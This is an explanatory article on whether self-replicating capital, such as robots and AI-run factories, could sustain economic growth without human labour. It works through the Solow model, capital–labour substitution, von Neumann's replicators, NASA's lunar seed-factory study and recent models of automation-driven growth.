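# Self-replicating capital and whether AI could drive economic growth without human labour

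## Why growth has depended on workers

Self-replicating capital is a stock of machines, buildings, robots and computers that can produce more of itself, including all the parts and materials it needs, without human labour. Capital here means produced things used to produce other things, which excludes money and shares because they are only claims on capital. No country has a self-replicating stock today. People still run the mines and chip plants, wire the factories and repair the equipment, so making more machines requires workers, and operating them usually requires additional workers.

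Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics has led economists to ask what would happen if growth no longer depended on workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that self-replicating machines would raise the growth rate dramatically. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also thinks an acceleration is quite possible, but expects the jobs that machines still cannot do to delay most of it. Both start from the same textbook account, in which the supply of workers limits growth.

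Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so doubling takes 35 years at 2% a year and about ten years at 7%. The approximation is less accurate at high rates. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, when the true figure is 2.6. At 100% a year, the doubling time is one year. According to Jones, US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, which amounts to a little over four doublings, or nearly a twentyfold rise.

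### An economy with one worker

The textbook account dates from 1956, when Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, and Trevor Swan, in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*, separately worked out what happens when people invest a steady fraction of their output, called the saving rate, and consume the rest. Their model uses a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital and human labour that go in. The version below adds depreciation, the part of the capital stock that wears out or that firms retire each year. Solow measured output after replacing worn-out capital and let the workforce grow, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with depreciation shown separately and the workforce fixed.

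Take this production function, with Y for output, K for capital and L for labour:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

With the conventional exponent of one-third on capital, 1% more capital and the same labour give about a third of 1% more output. Vollrath (2024), in *The Elasticity of Aggregate Output with Respect to Capital and Labor*, puts the US figure between 0.19 and 0.32 for 1948–1995 and between 0.24 and 0.37 for 1996–2018, so one-third is near the high end of these estimates.

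Now suppose there is one unit of labour, a saving rate of 24% and depreciation of 6% a year. That depreciation rate is realistic as an average, since it is close to the 6.5% default in *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation. But rates vary widely by type of capital. In European data assembled by Jerbashian (2024) in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, computing and communications equipment depreciates by about 20% a year, while buildings and conventional machinery together depreciate by 3.6%.

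| Capital | Output | Investment (24% of output) | Depreciation (6% of capital) | Yearly change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 | +0.14 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 27 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 1.62 | −0.90 |

With one unit of capital, investment is four times depreciation and the capital stock grows by 18% a year. With four units, the growth rate falls to about 3.5%. At eight units, all investment goes to replacing capital that wears out, so both capital and output stop growing. Economists call this the steady state. Setting investment equal to depreciation gives 0.24 × K^(1/3) = 0.06 × K, so K^(2/3) = 4 and K = 8. An economy that began with 27 units would shrink to eight.

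Suppose people then double their saving rate to 48%. Investment jumps to 0.96 against depreciation of 0.48, so capital starts growing at 6% a year and output at about 2%. Output rises from 2 to 2.45 in the first 17 years but only to 2.65 in the next 17, and growth stops again when output reaches about 2.83 and capital 22.6. People then consume slightly less than they did before, 1.47 a year against 1.52, because nearly half of output goes to maintaining a much larger stock of machines. Saving even more can't sustain growth either, since output would level off at about 4.1 even if people saved everything they produced.

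Growth stops because capital has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less output than the one before. Adding seven units of capital to the first raises output from 1 to 2, but raising it from 2 to 3 takes another nineteen. This happens because one person has to work with all the machines. A machinist gets much less out of a tenth lathe than out of the first, even if the two are equally good.

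Returns to investment fall because the workforce is fixed. If a second worker joins the first and capital doubles from 8 to 16, output also doubles, from 2 to 4, and each machine yields as much as before. (A production function with this property has constant returns to scale.) Investment therefore keeps its full effect as long as the workforce grows as fast as the number of machines. In Solow's own version, the workforce grows at a constant rate, and capital and output eventually grow at that same rate, so output per worker stops growing.

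Solow knew that this result depended on the assumption that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". He stated it in a footnote to his 1956 paper, to explain why part of the paper seemed to conflict with a theorem about balanced growth that he and Paul Samuelson had proved earlier. That theorem assumed that every good helps to produce every other good.

### What has kept growth going

Actual economies did not level off, and the usual explanation is technology, particularly technology that lets each hour of labour produce more. Suppose better methods let the one worker in the example do the work of two. She then counts as two units of labour in the production function. At the original saving rate, capital settles at 16 and output at 4, twice the old level, without any new workers.

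Economists call such technology labour-augmenting. If it improves by 2% a year, the steady state rises by 2% a year, and capital and output follow. Trammell and Korinek estimate that it has improved by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. They also suggest why inventors would concentrate on labour. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so labour becomes the scarcer input and limits output. Inventions that make the scarcer input more productive tend to be the most profitable.

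Investment still matters because it amplifies technical progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones give the standard formula for long-run annual growth in output per worker. It is g / (1 − α), where g is the annual rate at which technology raises the output of all inputs together and α is capital's exponent. With an exponent of one-third, technical progress of 1.33% a year leads to growth of 2%, because people invest part of the extra output and the new capital produces more. If g is zero, output per worker does not grow in the long run, whatever the saving rate.

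### Kaldor's regularities

In the 1950s and early 1960s the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several patterns that he thought any theory of growth should reproduce. The two most relevant here are that output per person grows at a roughly steady rate over long periods, and that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, stays roughly steady. The production function above reproduces the second pattern because, when firms pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, workers receive two-thirds of income however much capital there is.

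Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) point out in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* that Kaldor's 1961 paper contained no systematic data, and they check his list of growth regularities against post-war records for the United States and Britain. US output per worker grew by 1.8% a year from 1947 to 2017. Growth slowed from 2.7% in the first twenty years to 1.4% in the next twenty, then recovered to 1.7% before falling to 1.1% in the decade after 2007. The labour share in US companies fluctuated around 68% with no trend until about 1990 and has fallen since. Britain's fell in the 1970s and 1980s but later returned to its long-run average of two-thirds. Herrendorf and colleagues still consider the regularities a good first description of both economies, which seems fair as long as they are not treated as laws.

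The toy economy above also seems plausible when compared with American data. With labour-augmenting progress of 2% a year, its capital stock settles at three years' worth of output (the 24% saving rate divided by the sum of 6% and 2%). The American ratio has stayed around 2.9.

This steady growth is surprising because machines have been taking over human work the whole time. Aghion and colleagues trace automation back at least 200 years, through the spinning jenny, the steam engine, electricity and the computer chip. In the simplest automation model they discuss, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should have risen as machines took on more of the work, but neither did for most of the twentieth century. In lecture slides from February 2026, Jones says one possible explanation, which he calls pessimistic, is that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and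 AI may be the latest of them. But steady growth is fairly new. Trammell and Korinek note that world growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

### How easily machines stand in for people

How much the workforce limits growth depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines. The elasticity is 0.3 if firms respond by using 3% more capital per worker, and 2 if they use 20% more. When it is zero, capital and labour work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, and in Solow's example of this case surplus capital stands idle. Perfect substitutes are the other extreme, where one input can replace the other at a fixed rate however much of each is in use.

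The production function in the worked example has an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one. When the elasticity is below one, the two are gross complements. Accumulating capital then reduces its share of income, and the supply of labour limits how far output can rise. When the elasticity is above one, they are gross substitutes, and capital's share rises as it accumulates. Solow included a case with an elasticity of 2 and found that, with enough saving, output per worker could keep rising without technical progress.

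The evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one in real economies. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of the evidence, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their simple average was 0.9, close to the value of one assumed by the usual textbook function, but publication bias inflates this average. Researchers are more likely to publish estimates that are positive and statistically significant. A noisy study reaches significance only when its estimate is large, so the noisiest published studies tend to report the biggest elasticities. Correcting for this lowers the mean to 0.5, according to the 2021 working-paper version of the review. Giving more weight to the better methods lowers it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 0.6.

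The second adjustment depends on a judgement about which methods are best. Gechert and colleagues say that comparing industries instead of countries, and using information about what firms pay for capital as well as labour, is enough to bring the estimate down to 0.3. Someone who rejected both preferences would be left with about 0.5. GATE relies on a different survey, by Knoblach and colleagues, which puts the elasticity for whole economies between 0.45 and 0.87. These estimates differ considerably, but all are below one.

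With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of one, the one-worker economy gains much less from investment. If it starts from the same point (capital of 8, output of 2, two-thirds of income going to labour), doubling the saving rate raises output to about 2.31 instead of 2.83. Even an unlimited supply of free machines could not raise output above about 2.38. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be 3. If the low estimates are right, the textbook example overstates how much investment alone can raise output.

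Newer work complicates this by splitting capital into types. In his published 2026 paper, Jerbashian finds for a panel of European countries that computing equipment and intellectual property (which includes software) are together already gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital remains a gross complement. He derives an overall elasticity that is below one but rising, though this figure deserves some caution because his 2024 draft put it above one. The contrast between types looks more reliable, because Aum and Shin found a similar one in data on Korean firms, with an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labour and 1.6 between software and labour. For now, computing equipment and intellectual property are a small part of total capital, about 5% by value in the figures from Jerbashian's draft.

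Ruzic (2026), in *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, argues that past estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour disagree partly because they left out the materials, services and imports that firms buy, which displace labour more than they displace capital. When these are included, firms' mix of capital and labour responds 40–80% more strongly to wages than to the price of capital, so a single elasticity may be too simple a summary.

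Still, most of the evidence describes economies in which machines need people and building more machines does not increase the supply of people. Population growth depends on births and migration, and training a new worker takes most of two decades. In the one-worker economy, growth stopped at eight units of capital because there was no second worker to go with the next eight. That limit might not hold if factories could produce the second worker too.

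## What it means for capital to reproduce itself

For capital to reproduce itself, factories would have to build machines that do everything a worker does, and keep building them without hiring anyone. No single machine has to copy itself. A lathe can depend on a furnace and the furnace on a power station, as long as something in the stock of capital makes lathes, furnaces and power stations. The system can take sunlight, air and ore from outside, just as living things build their offspring from the matter around them, but it has to make its own motors and chips, because otherwise people would have to make them.

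A stock of capital doesn't replicate itself in the strict sense if people still repair the robots, drive the ore trucks or restart the software after a fault, even if the assembly line runs without them. A self-replicating stock must also make new capital faster than the old wears out.

Self-replicating capital is a narrower idea than investment. The world's industry already reproduces itself with human help, since nearly every machine now in use was made with older machines. Ordinary investment differs only in needing human labour, but that need was enough to stop growth in the one-worker economy.

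Trammell and Korinek use "self-replicate" for machines that automate production and "self-improve" for machines that automate research. Suppose each machine can build 0.3 machines a year and 6% of machines wear out each year. If the machines do nothing but build more machines, the stock grows by 24% a year, even if the design never improves. If they also invent better machines, the 0.3 rises and growth speeds up. But an AI could also design excellent robots that people still have to assemble, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone may not transform growth.

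Software is much easier to copy than physical machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a company that has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies, whereas making millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. But each running copy takes up computing capacity, so once the existing computers are full, more copies require more chips, buildings and power stations.

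Forethought expects replication to come from a set of factories that make parts for one another's machines. People tend to picture a single robot or printer that makes its own parts, but Forethought thinks individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. The history of the idea also supports this view, although the idea began with a single machine.

### Von Neumann's two models

After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. An old objection was that no machine could do this, because it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

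Von Neumann solved this problem by using the description twice. He imagined a machine moving about in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine first follows the tape to build a second machine with a blank tape, picking up parts and testing each until it finds the right one. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself, and switches the new machine on. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy for the daughter cell. Von Neumann also worked out a rigorous version on an endless grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states.

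So a machine can copy itself without contradiction, but the machine in this story is supplied with its parts. A 1980 NASA summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as part of *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, shows why this matters with a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and does the same for the next. Each robot has "reproduced", but whoever built the row did nearly all the work. A machine at the other extreme would be able to copy itself from a random mixture of atoms. The NASA team concluded that replication is a matter of degree, depending on how much order the surroundings already contain.

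Von Neumann addressed where the parts come from in separate work, which he presented at Princeton in 1932, well before he studied automata. It appeared in German in 1938 and in English as von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In this model, goods are made mainly from other goods. Each production process is a list of what it uses up and what it yields in one period. A machine goes in as one good and comes out as another, the same machine a year older, which accounts for wear and tear.

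Von Neumann looked for a state in which every process in the economy grows by the same factor each period. The good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits that growth. If an economy uses up 100 tons of steel and 10 machines in a year, and makes 120 tons and 11 machines, it can grow by at most 10% across all goods. The best mix of processes makes this limit as high as possible, and von Neumann proved that the resulting growth factor exists and is unique. The factor can be less than one, which means the processes don't replace everything they use up.

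The economy in von Neumann's model never runs short of workers, because he assumed that labour can expand without limit and counted workers' necessities among the inputs. Labour is therefore produced within the economy, as machines are. Solow assumed instead that capital can't produce labour. Robots that could do all the work would make von Neumann's assumption more realistic, with electricity and spare parts replacing workers' necessities as inputs.

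### A factory that grows on the Moon

The NASA team tried to design such a system in some detail. Sending workers to the Moon is expensive and dangerous, so the team proposed landing a "seed" factory that would build the rest of the lunar industry. The seed would weigh 100 tons, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would bring in lunar soil, chemical plants would separate it into elements, and a fabrication section would cast and machine the parts. Other robots would assemble these into new equipment under a roof of solar cells.

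The seed would take a working year to set up and would then make 100 tons of its own components every working year. The next stage would depend on how the factories work together.

| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each factory builds its own copy (tons a year) | Output if all build one copy together (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |

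If each factory builds its own copy, output doubles every working year. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each new factory starts helping sooner, and output eventually multiplies by about 2.7 every working year. The study's best-known projection, a million tons a year after ten years, uses the cooperative case and assumes that every machine can contribute to the next copy. Those ten years are working years, which the team's table lists as twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the lunar night.

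The team chose the 100 tons and the one-year copying time as trial values and checked whether a design could roughly meet them. The subsystems added up to an estimated 63 to 146 tons and needed 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. Freitas and Gilbreath call these figures crude estimates, and some look optimistic. For example, the design allows about three tons for making electronics, which seems too little, judging by modern chip plants. Its growth rates are better read as an illustration of what a one-year copying time would imply than as evidence that a factory could achieve it.

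### Closure

The study's more lasting contribution is probably its treatment of closure, the share of the parts and materials a system needs that it makes itself. A factory has full parts closure if it can make every one of its own components, down to the last screw. It also needs the right chemical elements, enough energy, and enough information to run everything without outside control. A lunar factory with human operators on Earth might make all its own parts but still fall short on information.

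A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a bearing machine, which may contain other parts that the factory can't make. The team argues that the list of parts it needs stays finite if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. With an average of one half, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of parts ends up with 2,000. With 0.9 it ends up with 10,000, and with one or more the list never ends. For the world's industry as a whole, with people running it, the list clearly ends. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that it was unknown how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

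To reproduce itself, a factory must make every part it needs, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering article, adds that the factory must also make the tools that make the parts.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had suggested that closure of 90–96% was attainable for particular products. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Even at 96% closure, the need for these imports would limit growth. Each ton of imports supports 25 tons of new factory, so if Earth sends four tons every year, the factory gains 100 tons every year, however large it has become. To keep doubling, it would need its imports to keep doubling too, so its growth would still depend on how fast people could make the vitamin parts.

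The last few per cent of closure can also require processing far more raw material. The NASA team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. In every case they considered, between 2 and 14 kilograms was enough for about 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, but 2,984 kilograms for one with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. Designers of a replicating system therefore have a strong reason to avoid rare materials, and the system wouldn't look much like a small version of today's industry. The team thought it might be cheaper to keep importing the last 5–10%.

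### When robots can make robots, and when it pays

A system can have a robot for every job and still fail to replicate itself if the robots use up more robot work than they produce. Mookherjee and Ray built a theory of automation around this point in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2022), and their earlier working paper (Ray and Mookherjee 2021) contains a simple example.

Robot makers in the example combine two inputs. One is machines, which here means all durable equipment. The other is tasks, which either people or robots can do. What they produce is robot services, meaning robot work that firms use up as they buy it, like hours of labour. With R for robot services, K for machines and T for tasks, the production function is

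R = 2 / (1/K + 1/T)

The elasticity of substitution between machines and tasks is 0.5, so extra machines are a poor substitute for missing tasks. With tasks fixed at one unit, output rises with the number of machines as follows.

| Machines | Robot services produced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 1.80 |
| 99 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

A unit of tasks yields at most two units of robot services, however many machines there are. Suppose robots do the tasks, and one unit of robot services does v times as much as one worker. If v is 0.4, ten units of robot services do four units of tasks, which yield at most eight units of robot services. The robots can do every job in the robot factory, but each round of production leaves fewer of them. If v is 0.6, the same ten units do six units of tasks, which yield up to twelve. In general, each round multiplies robot services by at most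 2v, so replication works only if v is above one half.

Even when v is high enough for robots to replicate, employing people may be cheaper. When v is 0.6, robots need three machines per unit of robot services to break even, and more to produce a surplus. By Ray and Mookherjee's price equation, a unit of robot services then costs as much as renting about 66 machines. Since that unit does only 0.6 of a worker's tasks, replacing one worker costs about 110 machine rentals, and firms would go on employing people until wages rose above that. If robots were as good as people (v equal to one), firms would switch to robots at a wage of only about six machine rentals.

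The example generalises. Ask whether firms could make one unit of robot services with less than one unit of robot services if machines were free. If they could, Ray and Mookherjee's self-replication condition holds. Suppose the production function has a constant elasticity of substitution σ and puts a weight of a on machines and 1 − a on tasks. When σ is one or more, the condition holds for any positive v, because cheap machines can reduce the need for tasks almost to nothing. When σ is below one, the condition is

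v > (1 − a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a robot would again need to do half of a worker's tasks. At 0.8 it would need to do 6%. At 0.3, the figure that Gechert and colleagues prefer for capital and labour in general, it would need to do 74%, and as the elasticity approaches zero the threshold approaches 100%. These numbers are only illustrative, since robot making may differ from the rest of the economy and the equal weights are an assumption. But replication is possible even if machines are poor substitutes for labour, provided that robots are good enough at making robots.

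When the condition fails, robot prices rise with wages. If people do the tasks in the robot factory in the earlier case where v is 0.4, each unit of robot services takes at least half a unit of human work, so it costs more than half a wage. It replaces 0.4 of a worker, so doing one worker's job with robots costs more than 1.25 times the wage. Higher wages don't make robots competitive, because they raise the cost of robots as well. In this example nobody ever makes robots, and labour keeps half of national income.

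Robots might be much better at packing boxes than at building more robots. In an older version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek analyse a simplified model in which a robot fully replaces a worker in making ordinary goods but only partly replaces one in making robots. Firms may then use many robots even though the self-replication condition fails. Output can rise above what people could produce alone, but it eventually stops growing because building robots still requires human labour. Being able to automate most of the economy is therefore weaker evidence of self-replication than being able to automate robot production. Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person can grow without limit if the condition holds and some savers are patient enough.

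Trammell and Korinek report that a 2017 version of the theory called this the "von Neumann singularity condition", after John von Neumann's work on automata. The name is a little misleading, because robots can replicate at a steady rate. Ray and Mookherjee (2020) explain in a footnote to a later draft that meeting their condition does not mean output becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Borderline cases

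RepRap is a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005 to print as many of its own parts as possible. It prints plastic brackets and gears, while its owner buys the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembles the printer. In the first phase of the NASA team's plan for demonstrating replication, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then has to do the same. The second phase adds other useful products, the third requires the robot to start from metal bars and sheets, and the last requires it to start from ore and soil. RepRap does a small part of the third phase, since it turns plastic feedstock into parts, but it fails the first because it can't assemble anything. People can use it to make more printers cheaply, but its closure is only partial.

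A robot factory with a human repair crew is harder to judge. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that it was to produce about $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million a year within five years with 200. That is far fewer people than an ordinary factory would employ, but if the staff then grew in proportion to output, ten more doublings of output would require more than 200,000 people. By the strict definition, such a factory doesn't replicate itself, even if it makes every part it uses. It could still grow a long way before it ran short of staff, particularly if each repairer could look after more robots over time.

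Breeding animals come closest to passing the test. National accounts treat breeding livestock as capital, and cattle on open grassland multiply without human help. Small animals multiply very fast. According to Forethought, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions. A farmed herd fails the test unless the system also produces the barns, feed and veterinary work it depends on. A wild-grazing herd passes, but it can only turn grass into more cattle, and it stops growing when the pasture is full. For growth in the wider economy, the capital stock would also have to make other things people want, or at least the machines that make them.

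A data centre can't build another data centre by itself. Its AI systems might design chips, write software for robots and manage a supply chain, and they can copy themselves onto any free computer within minutes, but all of this produces only information. A data centre could be part of a self-replicating stock of capital, but the rest of that stock would have to include chip plants, power stations, mines and construction robots, all running without people.

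## How self-replicating capital would sustain growth

Growth in the one-worker economy stopped because investment could add machines but not workers. If machines could do the work of making machines, investment would add labour as well as equipment, and output could keep growing with the same number of people. This conclusion depends on five premises, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. Machines can do all the work of making machines, including repairs. The evidence here is what robots can do in factories, mines and building sites, and how much growth an economy loses if a few jobs still need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such jobs weak links and expect them to restrain growth.
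2. Firms find machines cheaper than people for this work. Robot prices and wages bear on this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make as many robots as cars. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do.)
3. Machines make more than wears out. The best evidence comes from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Using American tables for 2017, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year if it reinvested everything.
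4. People reinvest part of the output. National accounts give the current rate. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of the same kind of data, private investment is about 18% of US output, and investment in physical capital is about 13%.
5. Nothing in fixed supply stops the growth. Data on land, minerals and energy bear on this. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%, and they don't expect a hard limit in the foreseeable future.

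### The growth rate when machines can replace workers

Trammell and Korinek start with the extreme case in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here A is what one unit of capital produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces. The economy can turn its output into either consumer goods or new capital, so A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

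Call the saving rate s and the depreciation rate d. Each year people add s × (AK + BL) to the capital stock, and dK wears out. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth rate of K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is the contribution of human work. It shrinks as capital accumulates, because the same workers are adding to an ever larger stock, so growth settles at sA − d. Suppose A is 0.5, with the same 24% saving rate and 6% depreciation as before. Growth then settles at 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.06, or 6% a year, and capital doubles every 11.6 years. (This assumes continuous compounding. With compounding once a year, doubling takes 11.9 years.)

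The textbook economy stopped growing at eight units of capital. The table shows the new economy, which starts with one unit of capital and has one worker who produces one unit of output a year.

| Years | Capital | Output | Growth of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 30% | 67% |
| 15 | 8 | 5 | 9% | 20% |
| 44 | 64 | 33 | 6.4% | 3% |
| 77 | 512 | 257 | 6.0% | 0.4% |

Capital passes eight units after 15 years and keeps growing, because the machines need no human operators and the hundredth adds as much output as the first. Doubling the saving rate to 48% permanently raises growth to 18% a year, so capital doubles in less than four years. In the textbook economy, the same change raised output by about 40% and then growth stopped.

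Self-replication alone isn't enough to sustain growth. Suppose A is 0.2. An average machine lasts about 17 years, so it could build more than three others in its lifetime if it did nothing else. But people consume 76% of output, which leaves only 0.8 new machines for each one that wears out. The growth formula gives 0.24 × 0.2 − 0.06 = −0.012, so the number of machines would fall by 1.2% a year if no one helped to build more. With the one worker's help, capital levels off at 20 units and output at 5. People would have to save more than 30% of output to keep this economy growing.

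Machines can sustain growth without being perfect substitutes for workers. If they are gross substitutes, each extra machine adds less than the one before, but its contribution falls towards a positive floor. That floor replaces A in the formula, and growth continues if the saving rate times the floor exceeds depreciation.

Industrial data can indicate how large A might be in practice. Binder's doubling time of about a year implies an A of roughly 0.75 if depreciation is 6%. But if only 13% of output went into physical capital, growth would settle at just under 4% a year, or at 0.5% if A were 0.5. Very fast growth therefore requires people to invest a much larger share of output than Americans do now. Binder expects them to, since one reason people don't build more factories today is that there would be no workers to staff them.

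### When only capital goods need no labour

Robots that can build machines might still be poor at teaching or nursing. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines make all the capital goods by themselves, but consumer goods and services still need people. A share s of the capital makes more capital, which grows at sA − d as before. The rest works alongside people to make consumer goods (C):

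C = ((1 − s) × K)^α × L^(1 − α)

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, and consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If capital grows at 6% a year and α is one-third, consumption grows at 2%. After a century there is about 400 times as much capital but only seven times as much consumption. Workers still receive two-thirds of the income from making consumer goods.

If labour and capital are gross complements in producing consumer goods, people benefit even less, because consumption approaches a ceiling that rises only if technology makes each hour of work more productive. If they are gross substitutes, consumption eventually grows as fast as capital.

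Trammell and Korinek set the middle case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly one. But the distinction between machines and consumption matters for interpreting forecasts of explosive growth. Binder measures physical output, and argues that an automated industry would grow just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. That seems right for the number of machines, but people who mainly want care, teaching or live music might see their consumption rise much more slowly than industrial output.

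### How rising wages bring in machines

A machine that can do a worker's job may go unused for decades because people are cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that growth can remove this obstacle even if the machine never gets cheaper. In their model, firms can spend capital on equipment for workers to use or on machine workers that replace people. One unit of capital spent on machine workers does the work of θ people, so replacing one person costs 1/θ units of capital.

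In an economy that has no machine workers yet, a unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. If firms spent the same unit on machine workers, it would add θ times the wage, which is θ × (1 − α)Y/L. Machine workers become the better investment once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

As capital accumulates, each worker has more equipment, so wages rise. Eventually firms earn more by adding another worker, even an expensive artificial one, than by giving existing workers more equipment. From then on, firms buy both, and returns to capital stop falling. If equipment has an exponent of one-third in the production function, a third of each new unit of capital goes into equipment and two-thirds into artificial workers.

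In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. With a capital exponent α of one-third, α/(1 − α) is one-half, so the threshold for capital per worker is half the price of a machine worker. It would therefore be worthwhile for American firms to pay up to about $850,000 for a machine that could do any worker's whole job.

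A machine worker that cost $1 million would be too expensive today, because capital per worker is still below the $500,000 threshold at which firms would buy one. If capital per worker grew by 2% a year, it would reach that threshold in about eight years. It would take about 90 years to reach the threshold for a $5 million machine. These figures assume that the machine lasts as long as other capital and needs no power or repairs. If the machine depreciated by 20% a year, as computing equipment does, firms would pay no more than roughly $380,000 for it now.

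Robots could cost far less than any of these amounts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. On a 40-hour week it would take 25 weeks. Power, repairs and computing would add to the cost, but they would have to be very expensive to change the conclusion. The difficult part is making a robot that can do the whole job.

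The argument also assumes that the machine's price doesn't rise with wages, which is reasonable only if robots can replicate.

The idea that firms would adopt machine workers once wages reached their cost is older. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in which this raised growth from 4.3% to 45% a year and cut the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. But his computers also get cheaper, with prices halving every two years. Once machine workers are in use, his formula for the growth rate, with his parameter values, is

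(a + 0.27 × p) / 0.23

where a is general technical progress, at 1% a year, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall, about 35% a year. If p is zero, growth is only 4.3%, against 2.9% without machine workers. The gain is small because Hanson deliberately assumed that doubling every input would less than double output. His 45% is therefore mostly a result of falling computer prices. Falling prices also give firms a reason to wait. With interest at 5%, a computer that loses 35% of its value each year has to earn about 40% of its price in a year to be worth buying now.

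### Cheap enough to use and cheap enough to grow

Machine workers can be worth buying but too expensive to sustain growth. *Automation and Growth in the Solow Model* (Sriket, 2026) adds automation to Solow's model and finds three possible outcomes, depending on the saving rate and the technology: the economy never automates, it automates but still stops growing, or it grows without limit.

All three can occur in the one-worker economy. The table keeps the same saving and depreciation rates, with no technical progress.

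| Cost of a machine worker (units of capital) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 | Firms never buy one, and output stops at 2.0 |
| 10 | Firms buy some, and output stops at 2.1 |
| 4 | Firms buy many, and output stops at 5.2 |
| 2 | Growth continues and settles at 2% a year |
| 1 | Growth continues and settles at 6.7% a year |

Firms start buying machine workers when the cost of one falls below 16 units, but growth continues indefinitely only when it falls below about 3. Between these two prices, automation makes people richer, but growth still slows. An economy with steady technical progress could get past this stage, because better technology raises the return on every kind of capital.

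Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation in dollars. They assume that people can invest in AI workers as well as ordinary capital and that technology stays the same. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that does one person's work is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

With a saving rate of 20%, this comes to about $15,000. They estimated that enough hardware to match the computing done by a human brain also cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices.

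The result depends heavily on that estimate. If an AI worker cost $150,000, the same formula would give growth of only about 6% a year, and depreciation of 6% would cancel it. The estimate covers computing hardware but not a robot body, which factory work would need. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat depreciation as small compared with 30%, which is not true of computing equipment. Their calculation shows that growth of 30% is possible without new technology, but only if complete machine workers are very cheap.

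### Growth without technical progress

Ray and Mookherjee prove that replicating robots and patient savers can make income per person grow without limit, even without technical progress. Their theorem doesn't rely on a particular production function for the whole economy. The economy can have any number of industries with different technologies, and people can retrain to change occupations. Robots can do every task at some cost, but firms use them only when they are cheaper than people.

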